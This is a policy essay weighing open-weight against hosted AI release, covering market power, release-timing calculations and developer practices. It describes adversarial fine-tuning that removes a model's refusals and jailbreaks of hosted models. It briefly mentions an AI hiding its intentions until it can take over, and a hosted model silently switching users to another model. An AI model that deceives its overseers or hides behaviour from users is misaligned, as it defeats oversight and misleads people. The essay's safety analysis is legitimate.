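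Large developers can try to influence the rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning Washington policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones.

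The evidence that AI companies have a motive to restrict open-weight models is clearer than the evidence that they have succeeded. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also acknowledges that barring US businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of open weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

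Developers can also use their strongest models themselves. Ball thinks American companies may pull far ahead over the next five years, partly by using AI internally to develop better AI. Publishing a model reduces this advantage only if it is about as strong as the one the company uses internally. A developer could publish every commercial model on launch day and still keep a better one for its own researchers.

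### The power of companies

In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warned of "digital feudalism". The essay observed that American developers were settling into a pattern of publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. It argued that if capable AI becomes essential to most work, people and public agencies will depend on a handful of companies whose models they cannot inspect or adapt.

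The AI Frontiers essay argues that frontier models should be open by default, with restrictions only where confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It accepts that developers might have to obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decisions. It argues partly from the judgement that the best models of 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a judgement that is much harder to defend for a model like GLM-5.3.

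Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her view in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Someone can hold that view and still accept a delay, since a model released six months late can still be a public good.

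Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 shows how a host can use its control in ways that affect potential competitors. The Stimson Center recounts that, at launch, the model notified users when it passed a risky request to an older model, but switched without notice in cases of suspected distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open research and misleading users, and two days after launch the company apologised and made the switch visible. Public criticism could correct this only because people had found out about the hidden switching.

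A few people may control decisions to withhold a model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned sale of shares, describes a structure in which a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust would elect a majority of the board and may restrain the founders, but customers and foreign governments have no vote in the trust or the founders' company.

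### The power of governments

Hosting a model also lets governments cut off its users, as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed. The Stimson Center thinks other countries learned from the order that the United States could withhold AI at will. It also notes that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so officials could use safety measures to discipline a company as well as to reduce risk.

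Ball says foreign officials had feared something like this before June. They imagine, for example, an American president in a dispute with Brazil switching off Brazilian public services that depend on hosted American models. Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy", because a government can regulate a commercial relationship but has much less control over a file that people already have.

Company power and state power need different remedies. If ten competing hosts replaced one, customers would have more choice and probably lower prices. But if all ten were American, a single order from the US government could still cut off every foreign customer. A law against such orders would not lower a dominant company's prices.

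Publishing a model's weights can also let governments do more. A company that hosts a model can refuse to let an army or police use it for certain purposes, but nobody can refuse them access to published weights. Lambert mentions the fear that the Pentagon could take an open model and use it however it liked. AI Frontiers concedes that closed access lets American companies suspend unauthorised users such as the Chinese army. Open weights therefore don't protect people from a government that wants to use AI against them, though they do protect people from one that wants to withhold it.

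### Evidence from the market

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a great deal of turnover among the leading AI companies and models, which is evidence against the idea that early leads are hard to reverse. They studied business use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many companies' models. The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and the number of developers on the marketplace rose from 43 to 85.

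Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Both companies sell hosted access, however, so customers switching between them does not weaken the dominance of closed models as a group.

Closed models' hold on the market looked stronger in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet consistently processed under 30% of the tokens. Over half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. This could reflect high switching costs, or closed models could have strengths that benchmarks miss.

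OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. It makes switching unusually easy, so its data probably overstate how readily customers move. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter covers just under 1% of all language model use.

Open models gained ground in 2026. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August had open weights. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had been the developer with the most requests for 51 weeks. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year, according to ifeng.com (2026), a Chinese news site drawing on Financial Times reporting. Such a large customer's plan to move most of its AI work is good evidence that switching costs can be overcome.

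AT&T may be unusual. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business outside a few areas such as highly regulated industries. Token counts also don't measure the value of the work. An earlier study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), concluded that closed models are used for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value ones. Closed developers could therefore keep most of the revenue even if open models processed most of the tokens.

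#### Do open models keep prices down?

Open models can limit what closed developers charge without winning many of their customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* explains that a customer who could credibly leave can bargain for a better price, so an open model can affect the market even if nobody uses it. Consultant Patience (2026) makes the same point about closed developers' profits in *Edition 15* of his newsletter.

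Open models probably protect some customers more than others. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models a market in which customers who gain little from AI take the cheap open option and those who gain most stay with premium models. A closed developer then does best by cutting prices for the customers in between. The most dependent customers, whom critics worry about, get the least protection.

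Some evidence fits this account. Speakers at a September 2026 conference said that open models, along with cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, were helping businesses limit costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Anthropic also cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 that month, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Competition from open models may have been the reason, but competition from OpenAI and Google could have had the same effect.

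The figures are fairly good evidence that no single company has locked in the market, but weaker evidence about whether a small group of closed developers has, because those developers seem to keep the most valuable work. All the figures come from a market in which open models were only months behind, so they show only that delays of that length have not ended competition. Nobody has observed a market in which developers withheld capable weights for several years.

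### How much power does publication spread?

Publishing weights does not give anyone the means to train the next model. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone does not spread power, because a few large companies control the computing power, data and other resources needed to build AI and use it at scale. AI Frontiers partly agrees, saying that if progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs, only a few well-funded companies will be able to build frontier models, and some may share them only for a time.

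Developers' behaviour supports that caution. The research firm RedMonk (2026), which tracks 96 models, found that about half were open in some form, but that many developers had changed their terms between models. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and later released gpt-oss as an open model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor. People who rely on open models still depend on a few companies to keep publishing them.

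Openness spreads the use of models much more than it spreads their development. Demirer and colleagues found that some of the open models they studied were each available from over 20 hosting companies, so a customer unhappy with one host could move to another without changing models. Patience reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open, a large model published in October, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. However, in Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named high computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, making it the most common one.

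Spreading power isn't always desirable. A small violent group that gains the ability to make a biological weapon becomes more powerful and makes everyone else less safe. Anthropic argues that a capable model might help people weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while building defences against it could take years. If so, releasing the model openly would shift power towards attackers, even if everyone received the same model.

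Anthropic considers open release irrelevant to its main fear, conquest or repression by an authoritarian government, because such a government could use models it had trained in secret. That reasoning fits China, which has leading AI developers. It applies poorly to a smaller dictatorship that could not train a frontier model but could run a published one for surveillance. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, which openly released models compete with, but this argument gives it no reason to oppose open release.

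#### Spreading power without publishing weights

Governments could address concentration more directly. Competition authorities could block mergers or exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies. They could also require hosts to let customers move their data and chat histories elsewhere, which would make switching easier whether or not the model was published.

Public computing would reduce dependence on the few companies that can afford large training runs. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July industry letter, asks for wider access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and tools, in addition to open weights. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. Ball suggests that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could pay for larger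 efforts, though he doubts that a global consortium would be good for the world.

A law could also guarantee access to hosted models, for instance by requiring hosts to serve all lawful customers on equal terms and give notice before withdrawing a model. This would prevent hosts from favouring their partners, which critics fear when only selected organisations, such as those in Project Glasswing, get early access. But the law would need an exception for dangerous models, and governments could abuse it. Foreign customers would have little protection, because the country that guaranteed their access could change its law.

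A competition case can last for years, and a public computing centre has to be built before anyone can use it. Publishing a model is faster, which matters if the harm from concentration arrives within months. If the harm takes a decade, governments have time to act, and the case for accepting extra danger now is weaker.

### Temporary and indefinite withholding

The risk of entrenchment is a much stronger argument against indefinite withholding than against a short delay. A developer that hosts a model for two weeks before publishing it, as with GLM-5.3, has little time to build a lasting advantage. Over five years, customers could rebuild their businesses around the developer's servers, and potential competitors could give up. The Stimson Center strongly opposes making restriction permanent but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

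In the worked example, publishing achieved nothing once three customers had chosen. Real markets have no such precise threshold, but publishing may still achieve much less after some point, and nobody would know exactly when that point had passed.

Short delays can also add up to permanent control of the frontier. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and publishes each model's weights six months after its release. No model stays closed for long, but the company's best model is always closed. Customers who need that model have to use the company's servers, so the company keeps collecting the revenue and experience. AI Frontiers described a similar pattern, in which open models are kept permanently behind closed ones.

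A developer deciding about a single release could reasonably consider its own delay harmless and miss this effect, because the entrenchment comes from delaying every release. Similarly, the total danger from many open releases can exceed what any one of them adds. A fixed deadline for each model would prevent indefinite withholding but would not address a permanent gap. That would require occasional open release of a frontier model or one of the measures above.

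### Entrenchment in the release calculation

The release calculation can include this risk as an additional loss from waiting. Let K be the chance that withholding a safe model causes lasting entrenchment, multiplied by the harm the entrenchment would do. Publishing now is then better only if

**p/(1−p) < (xw + L + K) / [s·h·(T−d)]**

where L is the other benefits permanently lost by waiting. Suppose that entrenchment would cost 10 units a month for 20 years, or 2,400 units, and that six months of withholding has a 1% chance of causing it. Then K is 24. With L at zero and the other baseline values, the threshold moves from 1 in 950 to

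(6 + 24) / 5,700 = **1/190**

To show the effect of duration, the table assumes that doubling the wait quadruples the chance of entrenchment. The numbers are again invented.

| Months withheld | Chance of lasting entrenchment | Total loss if the model is safe (xw + K) | Publish now only if the odds of danger are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25% | 9 | About 1 in 630 |
| 6 | 1% | 30 | 1 in 190 |
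| 12 | 4% | 108 | About 1 in 53 |
| 24 | 16% | 408 | About 1 in 14 |
| 60 | 100% | 2,460 | About 1 in 2.3 |

On these assumptions, a developer who had to choose between publishing now and withholding for five years should publish, even if it estimated a 30% chance that it had missed a danger. Waiting three months is better than either, because that is long enough to notice the danger in the baseline case and loses only 9 units. Entrenchment is therefore mainly a reason to finish testing quickly and set a deadline. The developer should extend the deadline only if there is a realistic prospect of learning something new.

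Critics also cannot apply both this objection and the one about rivals in full unless the developer's advantage in customers or money outlasts its technical lead. If an open-weight model matches the developer's within six months, the developer has little time to entrench itself, and K is probably small. If no rival can catch up for years, K may be large, but withholding also keeps a dangerous capability out of reach for longer.

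Nobody can yet estimate K reliably, because it depends on how the market would have developed if the developer had published, which nobody can observe. Market share is also an imperfect measure of power, since a company with 20% of the market could have much more influence over governments than one with 60%.

Evidence from financial markets is ambiguous. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared long-term US government bond yields around 23 open releases and 24 closed ones. Yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of release to distribute the gains from AI differently. They may also expect open models to lead more companies to borrow and invest, or the dates may have coincided with other news. None of these explanations provides an estimate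 of the harm from entrenchment.

It is uncertain whether prolonged withholding would make power more or less concentrated. In Arthur's model, either of two competing technologies can lock in the market, and Mozilla reports that Chinese companies built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten. If early release entrenched a few open developers, or strengthened a repressive government for decades, waiting could reduce lasting concentrations of power.

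Even without a figure for K, a critic can say how large it would have to be. If the odds of a missed danger are 1 in 100, publishing now is better than waiting six months only if K exceeds 51 units, the equivalent of four years and three months of ordinary openness. At the entrenchment cost assumed above, the wait would need just over a 2% chance of causing entrenchment for K to be that large.

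## Should open release be judged more loosely, or hosted release more strictly?

All four objections narrow the difference between open-weight release and hosted deployment, but they don't establish which standard should change. A government could relax its test for publishing weights or tighten its test for hosted models. Critics of the irreversibility argument usually want the first. However, evidence that hosts struggle to control their models doesn't show that published weights are any safer.

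### Which way each objection points

| Objection | Direction it favours |
|---|---|
| Hosts have less control than they claim, because people can jailbreak hosted models and steal private weights | Stricter hosted deployment, with better safeguards and security before a developer serves a dangerous model |
| Waiting permanently destroys some benefits of openness | Looser open release, or a shorter wait |
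| Rivals soon publish an equivalent | Looser open release for a developer acting alone, but a stricter shared limit if developers can agree on one |
| Long withholding entrenches power | Looser open release, or a firm deadline for it |

The release calculation compares publishing now with hosting first, so anything that makes hosting more dangerous makes publishing look better. It leaves out the option of giving the public no access. Suppose a safe hosted model does 10 units of good a month and a safe open one does 11. A dangerous open model does 100 units of net harm a month, while a dangerous hosted one does 20 because safeguards prevent the rest. Over one month, hosting is better than releasing nothing if the odds of danger are below 10 to 20, or 1 to 2, and publishing is better than releasing nothing if they are below 11 to 100, or about 1 to 9.

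Now suppose a jailbreak spreads, and a dangerous hosted model does 80 units of harm instead of 20. The threshold for hosting tightens to 10/80, or 1 in 8, which is close to the unchanged threshold for publishing of 1 in 9. If openness were worth 20 units a month instead of 11, the threshold for publishing would loosen to 1 in 5, and the threshold for hosting would not change.

Relaxing the test for open release because hosts are careless would also create a bad incentive. A company could strengthen the case for releasing its model openly by neglecting the safeguards on the hosted version.

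If hosted models had to meet exactly the same standard as open ones, developers would lose a way to learn from monitored use while they can still withdraw the model, and they would have less reason to choose hosting over open release. It makes more sense to tighten the hosted standard where a single answer could do permanent harm, such as a design for a biological weapon.

### Three positions on the burden of proof

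Whichever standard changes, someone has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be impossible.

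#### Open by default

An essay published by AI Frontiers puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. It treats risk as the product of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. It argues that nobody would accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and that AI should be treated the same way. It makes an exception for technology whose makers intend it for unlawful misuse, or that has no other plausible use.

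The essay gives two further reasons. The first is that others besides model developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The second is that licensing and liability rules burden open developers most, because they cannot control what people do with their models and so cannot easily show that they comply.

If Krueger is right about the tests, demanding proof of safety amounts to banning capable open models, which is a good objection to that demand. But the essay is less convincing when it uses low confidence to discount a danger. A guessed 1% chance of disaster implies the same expected harm as a carefully measured one, but more testing could improve the guess, which is a reason to test before taking an irreversible step. Low confidence supports going ahead only once further testing would teach the developer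 little. The comparison with groceries also fails because a shop can recall contaminated food.

AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluations before release. Its remaining disagreement with *Beyond the Binary* is about what a developer may do when the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. AI Frontiers would let the developer release the model, while *Beyond the Binary* would have the developer wait for credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

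#### A wider margin of safety

Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai, take a position between those two. They would set a lower capability threshold for concern when the weights will be public, but would not require proof that a model is harmless. They decide how much lower the threshold should be by considering four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes with open weights |
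|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, including where nobody is monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities on which a harmful plan depends | What counts is the most a well-resourced team could get out of the model by fine-tuning it |
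| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can adapt the model, but may not do so faster than attackers |

Environment, threat source and capability determine how much danger a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb given its resilience.

If a hosted model could help someone make a known virus, the developer can filter requests and close accounts. If the weights are public, a professional team can remove the refusals and post the result, and a novice can then download it without knowing anything about fine-tuning. The same ability might therefore be acceptable in a hosted model but not in an open one. The open model might become acceptable if every DNA supplier screened its orders.

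Tse and colleagues then sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. The amount of testing they call for also depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, while one far behind needs only a simplified evaluation. This partly answers the objection about rivals.

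The wider margin depends on hosted safeguards working. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people have misused hosted models through their ordinary interfaces. If the safeguards are poor, Tse and colleagues' reasoning would lower the trigger for hosted models and leave the trigger for open models unchanged.

The framework's main weakness is that it has no numbers. It calls for a holistic judgement across the dimensions, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both say they had followed it. Its own example of good practice is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. The company made the weights public even though it was worried about the model's hacking skills.

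#### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests leaving open models alone until one causes a first, limited disaster. He thinks governments hate preparing for threats but react strongly once something has happened, so campaigning for limits now would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. He would reserve early action for dangers where the first warning would come too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

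By that test, action on criminal hacking can wait, because Alexander expects billions of dollars in damage to bring about a ban long before the internet collapses. He is more worried about biological attacks, but points out that most people who attempt them are incompetent, and that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. At that earlier stage, an attack that would have killed one person might kill two, and governments would panic and ban open weights.

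Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase in effectiveness. If recognisably AI-assisted attacks happen at random, *a* times a year on average, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*at*). Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which would take 18 months at one doubling every two months, or six months at one every 20 days.

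| Recognised attacks per year | Chance of no warning in 6 months | Chance of no warning in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 37% | 5% |
| 4 | 14% | Under 1% |

The rates are invented, but they show how much the plan depends on frequent attacks or slow progress. Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would help the plan. He also expects hacking to alarm governments before biological threats do. But that alarm would lead to a ban on open weights only if investigators could trace the damage to an open model, which is hard when the attacker runs it in private.

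Governments also cannot recall published models by banning new ones. Suppose a model published in January causes a small disaster in December, and governments ban further releases at once. Every model published in between remains available, and the next attacker can use the newest. The disaster shows what an eleven-month-old model can do, but the world has to live with the best model published by December. Waiting for a small disaster before banning releases is safe only if the harm that model could do is still tolerable.

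The risk from models already released may not stay tolerable. Alexander takes some comfort from the idea that people can use an open model but not improve it, which is true of most users but not of well-funded developers. Z.ai, for example, produced GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model as GLM-5.2. Someone could privately do the same with any open model released before a ban.

Alexander's approach is more reasonable for hacking than for biology. After a first wave of attacks, software companies can fix the flaws, leaving the old models with fewer targets. There is no comparably quick way to make people less vulnerable to a new virus.

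### Practices that meet some of the objections

Several developers have looked for ways to reduce the danger of a release, or learn more about it, without withholding the model for long.

#### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a copy of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

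They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from security competitions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the result would reach its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that its hosted model o3 fell short of that level, so the researchers compared the result with o3.

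| Area | How the fine-tuned model did |
|---|---|
| Biology, four internal tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the rest |
| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking, professional competition challenges | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
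| Hacking, five simulated networks | No successes without hints |

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues also found that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They had not fine-tuned those models for harm, so if anything the comparison overstates how much danger gpt-oss added.

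These tests examine the modified copies an attacker would make, so they give evidence that ordinary hosting cannot provide. They also suggest a way around Krueger's problem, because even if a test cannot prove that a model is safe, it can show that the model is no more capable than one whose risks people already accept. Any conclusion about safety then depends on whether the earlier judgement about o3 was right. Most of the tests also measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, and the researchers warn that better tools or more training data might have brought out more capability.

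METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine (METR, 2025). METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but they don't know what result would have stopped the release. The review was also limited because METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication.

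This testing took place before the launch, so OpenAI could publish the weights the day it announced the model, and users lost little time. The objection about entrenchment remains. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the best closed models, and that GPT-5 came out two days later. If a model passes by being no more capable than an existing hosted one, an open model at the frontier will never pass the same test.

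Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release, although Thinking Machines later did so for Inkling.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to Axios, Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once it released the weights.

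The delay produced little evidence that outsiders can use. The download page for *GLM-5.3* gives detailed capability scores, which show that the model can build exploits, but it includes no findings from the two weeks of testing. Outsiders cannot tell from the page what the partners tried, what Z.ai changed as a result, or what would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. The page also records about 410,000 downloads in a month, so Z.ai could not have changed or withdrawn every copy in response to a later finding.

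Two weeks is too short for much entrenchment, and honest users lost little by waiting. The delay is a weaker answer to the objection about defenders, because Z.ai's partners got a head start but everyone else who wanted to run the model on their own machines received the weights on the same day as the attackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He leads a competitor, but Z.ai evidently shared some of his concern.

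The delay also did nothing to stop rivals. This time the rival was Z.ai, whose release ended whatever protection other developers had gained by keeping similar abilities private.

#### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by reducing its hacking ability before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (24 October 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

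The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. How much it hinders attackers depends on which tasks the model now fails. If the failures were random, a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 96%. If they are concentrated among the hardest attacks, the removal hinders attackers more than one would expect from the score.

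Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and they are now on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

Research on removing dangerous data has produced mixed results. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences for open models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. The best results come from filtering the text used in a model's initial training. Maier says Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever hacking knowledge that model had.

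OpenAI had less success with biology. It roughly halved several biological datasets in the initial training of gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can separate attacking skills from defensive ones, since they overlap so much. They add that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

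The 81% score is for the model as Moonshot published it. A test like OpenAI's, in which researchers retrain the model on hacking, would show how much of the missing ability an attacker could restore.

Removing training data avoids a long delay, so it does little to entrench anyone and preserves most of the benefits of openness. But defenders also lose some of the model's skill, and investigators like those at Hugging Face need a model that understands attacks. Removing the data also doesn't help much when rival models are available, since a criminal who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro inadequate can download GLM-5.3.

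#### Tiered and delayed release

In a tiered release, a developer widens access in steps, for example from a few testers to all hosted users and then to anyone who wants the weights. The evidence from each step depends on what people can do with the model, so ordinary hosted use reveals little about modified copies. Casper and colleagues discuss a step that would reveal more, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. They suggest that a developer preparing for open release would usually not restrict the data customers train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Some attackers would probably wait for the weights to avoid being observed, but the developer would at least learn how ordinary fine-tuning affects the safeguards.

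A developer can also release part of a model, letting users run most of it on their own machines while keeping some layers on its servers. The developer can still withdraw the model, but the users' machines and the servers have to exchange data for every word or word fragment the model produces, which slows it down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers if there are only a few. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems of this kind can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

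When a model is released in tiers, a short tier may end before anyone notices a danger. A long tier delays defenders and helps the host entrench its position. If selected partners hold the weights during a tier, there is also a risk of a leak.

Developers could reduce these problems by announcing in advance which results would open the next tier, which would stop the release, and when they will decide. METR makes a similar recommendation for dangerous capabilities, saying that developers would ideally publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. If new tests require changes, developers could share them with the public or outside reviewers before running evaluations. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer published because the model had passed or because the planned date had arrived.
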